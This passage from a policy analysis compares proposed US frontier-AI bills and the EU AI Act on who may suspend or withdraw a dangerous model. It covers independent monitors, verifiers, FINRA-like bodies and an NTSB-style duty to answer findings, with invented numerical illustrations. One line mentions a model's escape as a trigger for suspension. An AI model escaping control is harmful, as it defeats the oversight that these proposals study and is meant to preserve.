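|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | Commerce Secretary | President, with Senate consent; dismissal at will | Choice | No federal official, if the ground is imminent catastrophe | The Secretary, then a federal court |
| FRONTIER, revised | Commerce, with a new regulator | Inside a department the president controls | Choice | States with stronger laws; otherwise general law | General law |
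| AI Kill Switch | Homeland Security | President, with Senate consent for its Secretary; dismissal at will | Choice | General law | General law |
| MONITOR | Commerce, with a new regulator | Inside a department the president controls | No release without approval | States with stronger laws; otherwise general law | General law |
| SAFE, draft | Commerce Secretary | President, with Senate consent; dismissal at will | Choice | States with stronger laws; otherwise general law | General law |

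Developers have also proposed terms. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it arguably makes blocking a dangerous release harder than it is today. If he is right, the draft would increase forbearance. Anthropic had lost two models to a government letter, so it had an obvious reason to worry more about seizure.

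### Does a cabinet secretary always decide?

The July FRONTIER Act expressly gives a cabinet secretary the final say, and according to Hashim and colleagues, so does the SAFE draft. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to a department headed by a cabinet secretary. Hashim and colleagues mention only a new regulator inside Commerce for the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revision, so it is unclear whether the Secretary would personally decide under either.

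A regulator can be part of a department and still be independent of its secretary. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission is formally part of the Department of Energy, but the Energy Secretary cannot direct its decisions. Congress could give an AI regulator in the Commerce Department the same independence from the Commerce Secretary. The president could still dismiss the regulator's heads, for the constitutional reasons given earlier, so all the bills ultimately leave him with power over the decision.

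The bills' sponsors usually use "independent" to mean independent of the industry. The FRONTIER Act's "independent verification organizations" would have to prove that AI companies do not control them, and the Government Accountability Office would report on this every year. In September, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside developers (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Such monitors could stop a company from hiding a dangerous test result, but a president could still ignore it.

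### Proposals for more distance from the president

Rasser's proposal, a statutory security review agency with some protection from politics, comes closer to an independent authority than any of the bills. The Supreme Court has probably made the protection against dismissal unworkable. A permanent staff, published standards and his 72-hour emergency review would remain possible, and each would have made the June letter harder to write. Those features mainly restrain hasty or opportunistic action. To reduce forbearance, the agency would also need a deadline for its decisions.

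ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants an agency outside the Commerce Department. This would remove one conflict of interest, because the Commerce Secretary, whose main job is to promote American business, would otherwise decide whether to halt one of its most successful products. It would not by itself end the president's control. The Environmental Protection Agency is outside every cabinet department, and presidents can still replace its head whenever they like. A separate agency would do more to prevent the government from holding back than to prevent it from seizing a developer, because the agency's head would have fewer commercial reasons not to act but would be just as exposed to an order from the White House.

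Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, have favoured a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, examines them and can fine or expel them. The firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, approves its rules and hears appeals. A draft executive order to set up an AI version has stalled. FINRA is effective because a federal law obliges nearly all brokerages to belong to it. Trump could not create such a law for the AI body by signing the order.

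Some would give the decision to a private organisation because a president cannot dismiss its heads. But in November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokerages, from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges thought that letting a private body put a firm out of business without government review was probably unconstitutional. A similar body for AI could test models and set standards, but a public official, whom the president can dismiss, would probably need a chance to review any order to shut a developer down.

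FINRA also has thousands of members, so no single brokerage dominates it. A body for frontier developers would have about half a dozen members. They might protect one another from a hostile government, which would make seizure less likely, but go easy on one another's models, which would make forbearance more likely. They might also find reasons to suspend a newcomer's models.

### What the European Commission can do

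Agreement on how to regulate frontier AI is strongest for measures that require the least of governments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a consensus is emerging on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. The European Union has gone further and given one body the power to remove a model from the EU market.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $60 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.8 billion, which the FRONTIER Act's penalty for a single violation would reach in 180 days.

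National governments nominate the commissioners, and the European Parliament approves them for five-year terms. The EU's treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government. Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, and the Commission's president can require one member to resign. No national leader can dismiss a commissioner the way an American president can dismiss a cabinet secretary. Only the Commission supervises these models, so national regulators cannot easily bypass it. The EU's courts can annul the Commission's decisions and cancel, reduce or increase its fines.

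This protects against one politician's grudge better than any of the American bills does. It gives less assurance that the Commission would act when it should, because withdrawing a model is optional and the Commission has other interests to protect. The Commission negotiates the EU's trade agreements, and in 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Before withdrawing an American model, the Commission might have to weigh the model's danger against the risk of US tariffs on European cars. The Commission also proposes EU laws, and in November 2025 it proposed postponing some of the AI Act's other requirements.

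The AI Act partly separates finding a danger from acting on it. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, and the Commission may then investigate. Like a private verifier's referral under the FRONTIER Act, the alert does not oblige its recipient to act.

### Separating the finding from the order

Congress could require an elected official, or a secretary who reports to one, to respond to such a warning by either suspending the model or publicly refusing to. An independent body would decide whether the model had met the trigger. American aviation shows why the duty to respond matters.

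In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. The pilots landed safely, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which then as now could not ground aircraft, recommended changes to the door. The Federal Aviation Administration could have made the changes compulsory but settled for a voluntary arrangement with the manufacturer. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Within a year Congress had separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation and required the Secretary of Transportation to answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

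An AI version would need a deadline of days rather than months. A refusal would also need to leave the official worse off, though not by too much. In the earlier illustration, the short-sighted official sees a benefit of 10 and a loss of 15 in suspending a careless developer's model, so acting leaves him 5 worse off. Suppose a careful developer's model still carries a 1 percent risk. The official sees a benefit of only 5 in suspending it, so acting would leave him 10 worse off, and society is also better off keeping the model. If he loses 8 by refusing publicly, he suspends the careless developer's model and refuses to suspend the careful one's, and both decisions are right. If he loses 12, he suspends both, and the body that makes the findings is in effect making the decision.

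The body's decision could instead take effect unless the official stopped it, as in Europe's procedure for failing banks. Or a suspension could require approval from both the body and the official, much as a takeover under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act requires several approvals.

Another invented example compares them. The body would suspend 90 percent of careless developers' models and, by mistake, 10 percent of careful developers' models. The official would suspend 50 percent of the careless developers' models, because he is reluctant to act, and 30 percent of the careful developers' models, because he is prone to grudges. If he has to answer the body's findings in public, he acts on 70 percent of them. If the body's orders take effect automatically, he stops 20 percent of them. In the last two rows, the official and the body reach their views separately.

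| Arrangement | Careless developers suspended | Careful developers suspended | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| Body alone | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| Body finds, official must act or refuse publicly | 63% | 7% | 56 |
| Body's order stands unless the official stops it | 72% | 8% | 64 |
| Both must approve | 45% | 3% | 42 |
| Either can act | 95% | 37% | 58 |

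In the earlier illustration, precautions were worthwhile for a developer only if the difference was more than about 27 points. The difference is smaller than that with the official alone and larger under every arrangement that involves the body.

A public answer reduces both forbearance and wrongful suspensions compared with leaving everything to the official. Action by default reduces forbearance further but slightly increases wrongful suspensions. If the official and the body must both approve, wrongful suspensions nearly disappear, but forbearance gets worse because a reluctant official or a mistaken body can block action. If either can act alone, few dangerous models keep running, but nothing stops an opportunist from suspending models wrongfully.

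All this depends on the body deciding independently. If a president could dismiss its members and they copied his view, requiring both approvals would produce the same 50 and 30 percent as requiring the official's approval alone. A duty to explain publicly would still leave a record, but the finding and the answer would come from the same person.

The number of approvals required could differ by measure. Requiring two before the state appoints outside managers is reasonable, because a mistake is hard to undo. For a short suspension, one approval could be enough to halt a model, with two needed to let it resume. Bank law similarly requires a regulator that wants to delay a receivership to get the FDIC's agreement. Requiring two approvals to resume makes forbearance harder once a suspension has begun, but it also makes it harder for a company suspended because of a grudge to get its model back.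 Such a company would need a quick hearing before a judge.

### Who should make the finding?

The FRONTIER Act gives the assessment to private organisations, and the government is already encouraging a market for them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. Government evaluators would probably be more independent of the developers, but they work for the president, so they may find it harder to report that a model he favours is dangerous.

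Private verifiers have the opposite problem, because the developers hire them. The July bill tries to counter this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has approved turn out to lack adequate precautions. A verifier can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, which gives it a good reason to point out problems. But the Under Secretary must also revoke a licence if new technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete, and because the field changes so fast, an unfriendly official could make that claim about almost any verifier.

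The verifier may also be less willing to report a problem if its finding automatically triggers action. Under the July bill, a referral only asks the Secretary to consider an order, so it doesn't necessarily shut down the client's main product. If a referral suspended the model automatically, the verifier might wait for more evidence, and the developer would look for a more lenient verifier. Courts might also object to giving a private company's decision that effect, as they did in FINRA's case. Automatic action would therefore work better if a public body made the finding, or if the trigger were an event that needs little interpretation, such as a model's escape.

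As a smaller change, Congress could amend section 8 to require the Secretary, within 72 hours of a referral, either to issue a provisional order or to publish a signed refusal with secret details removed. The developer would keep its right to a hearing, and the order would still expire. The Secretary could still refuse because the president told him to, but he would have to sign the refusal himself before anyone knew whether the verifier was right.
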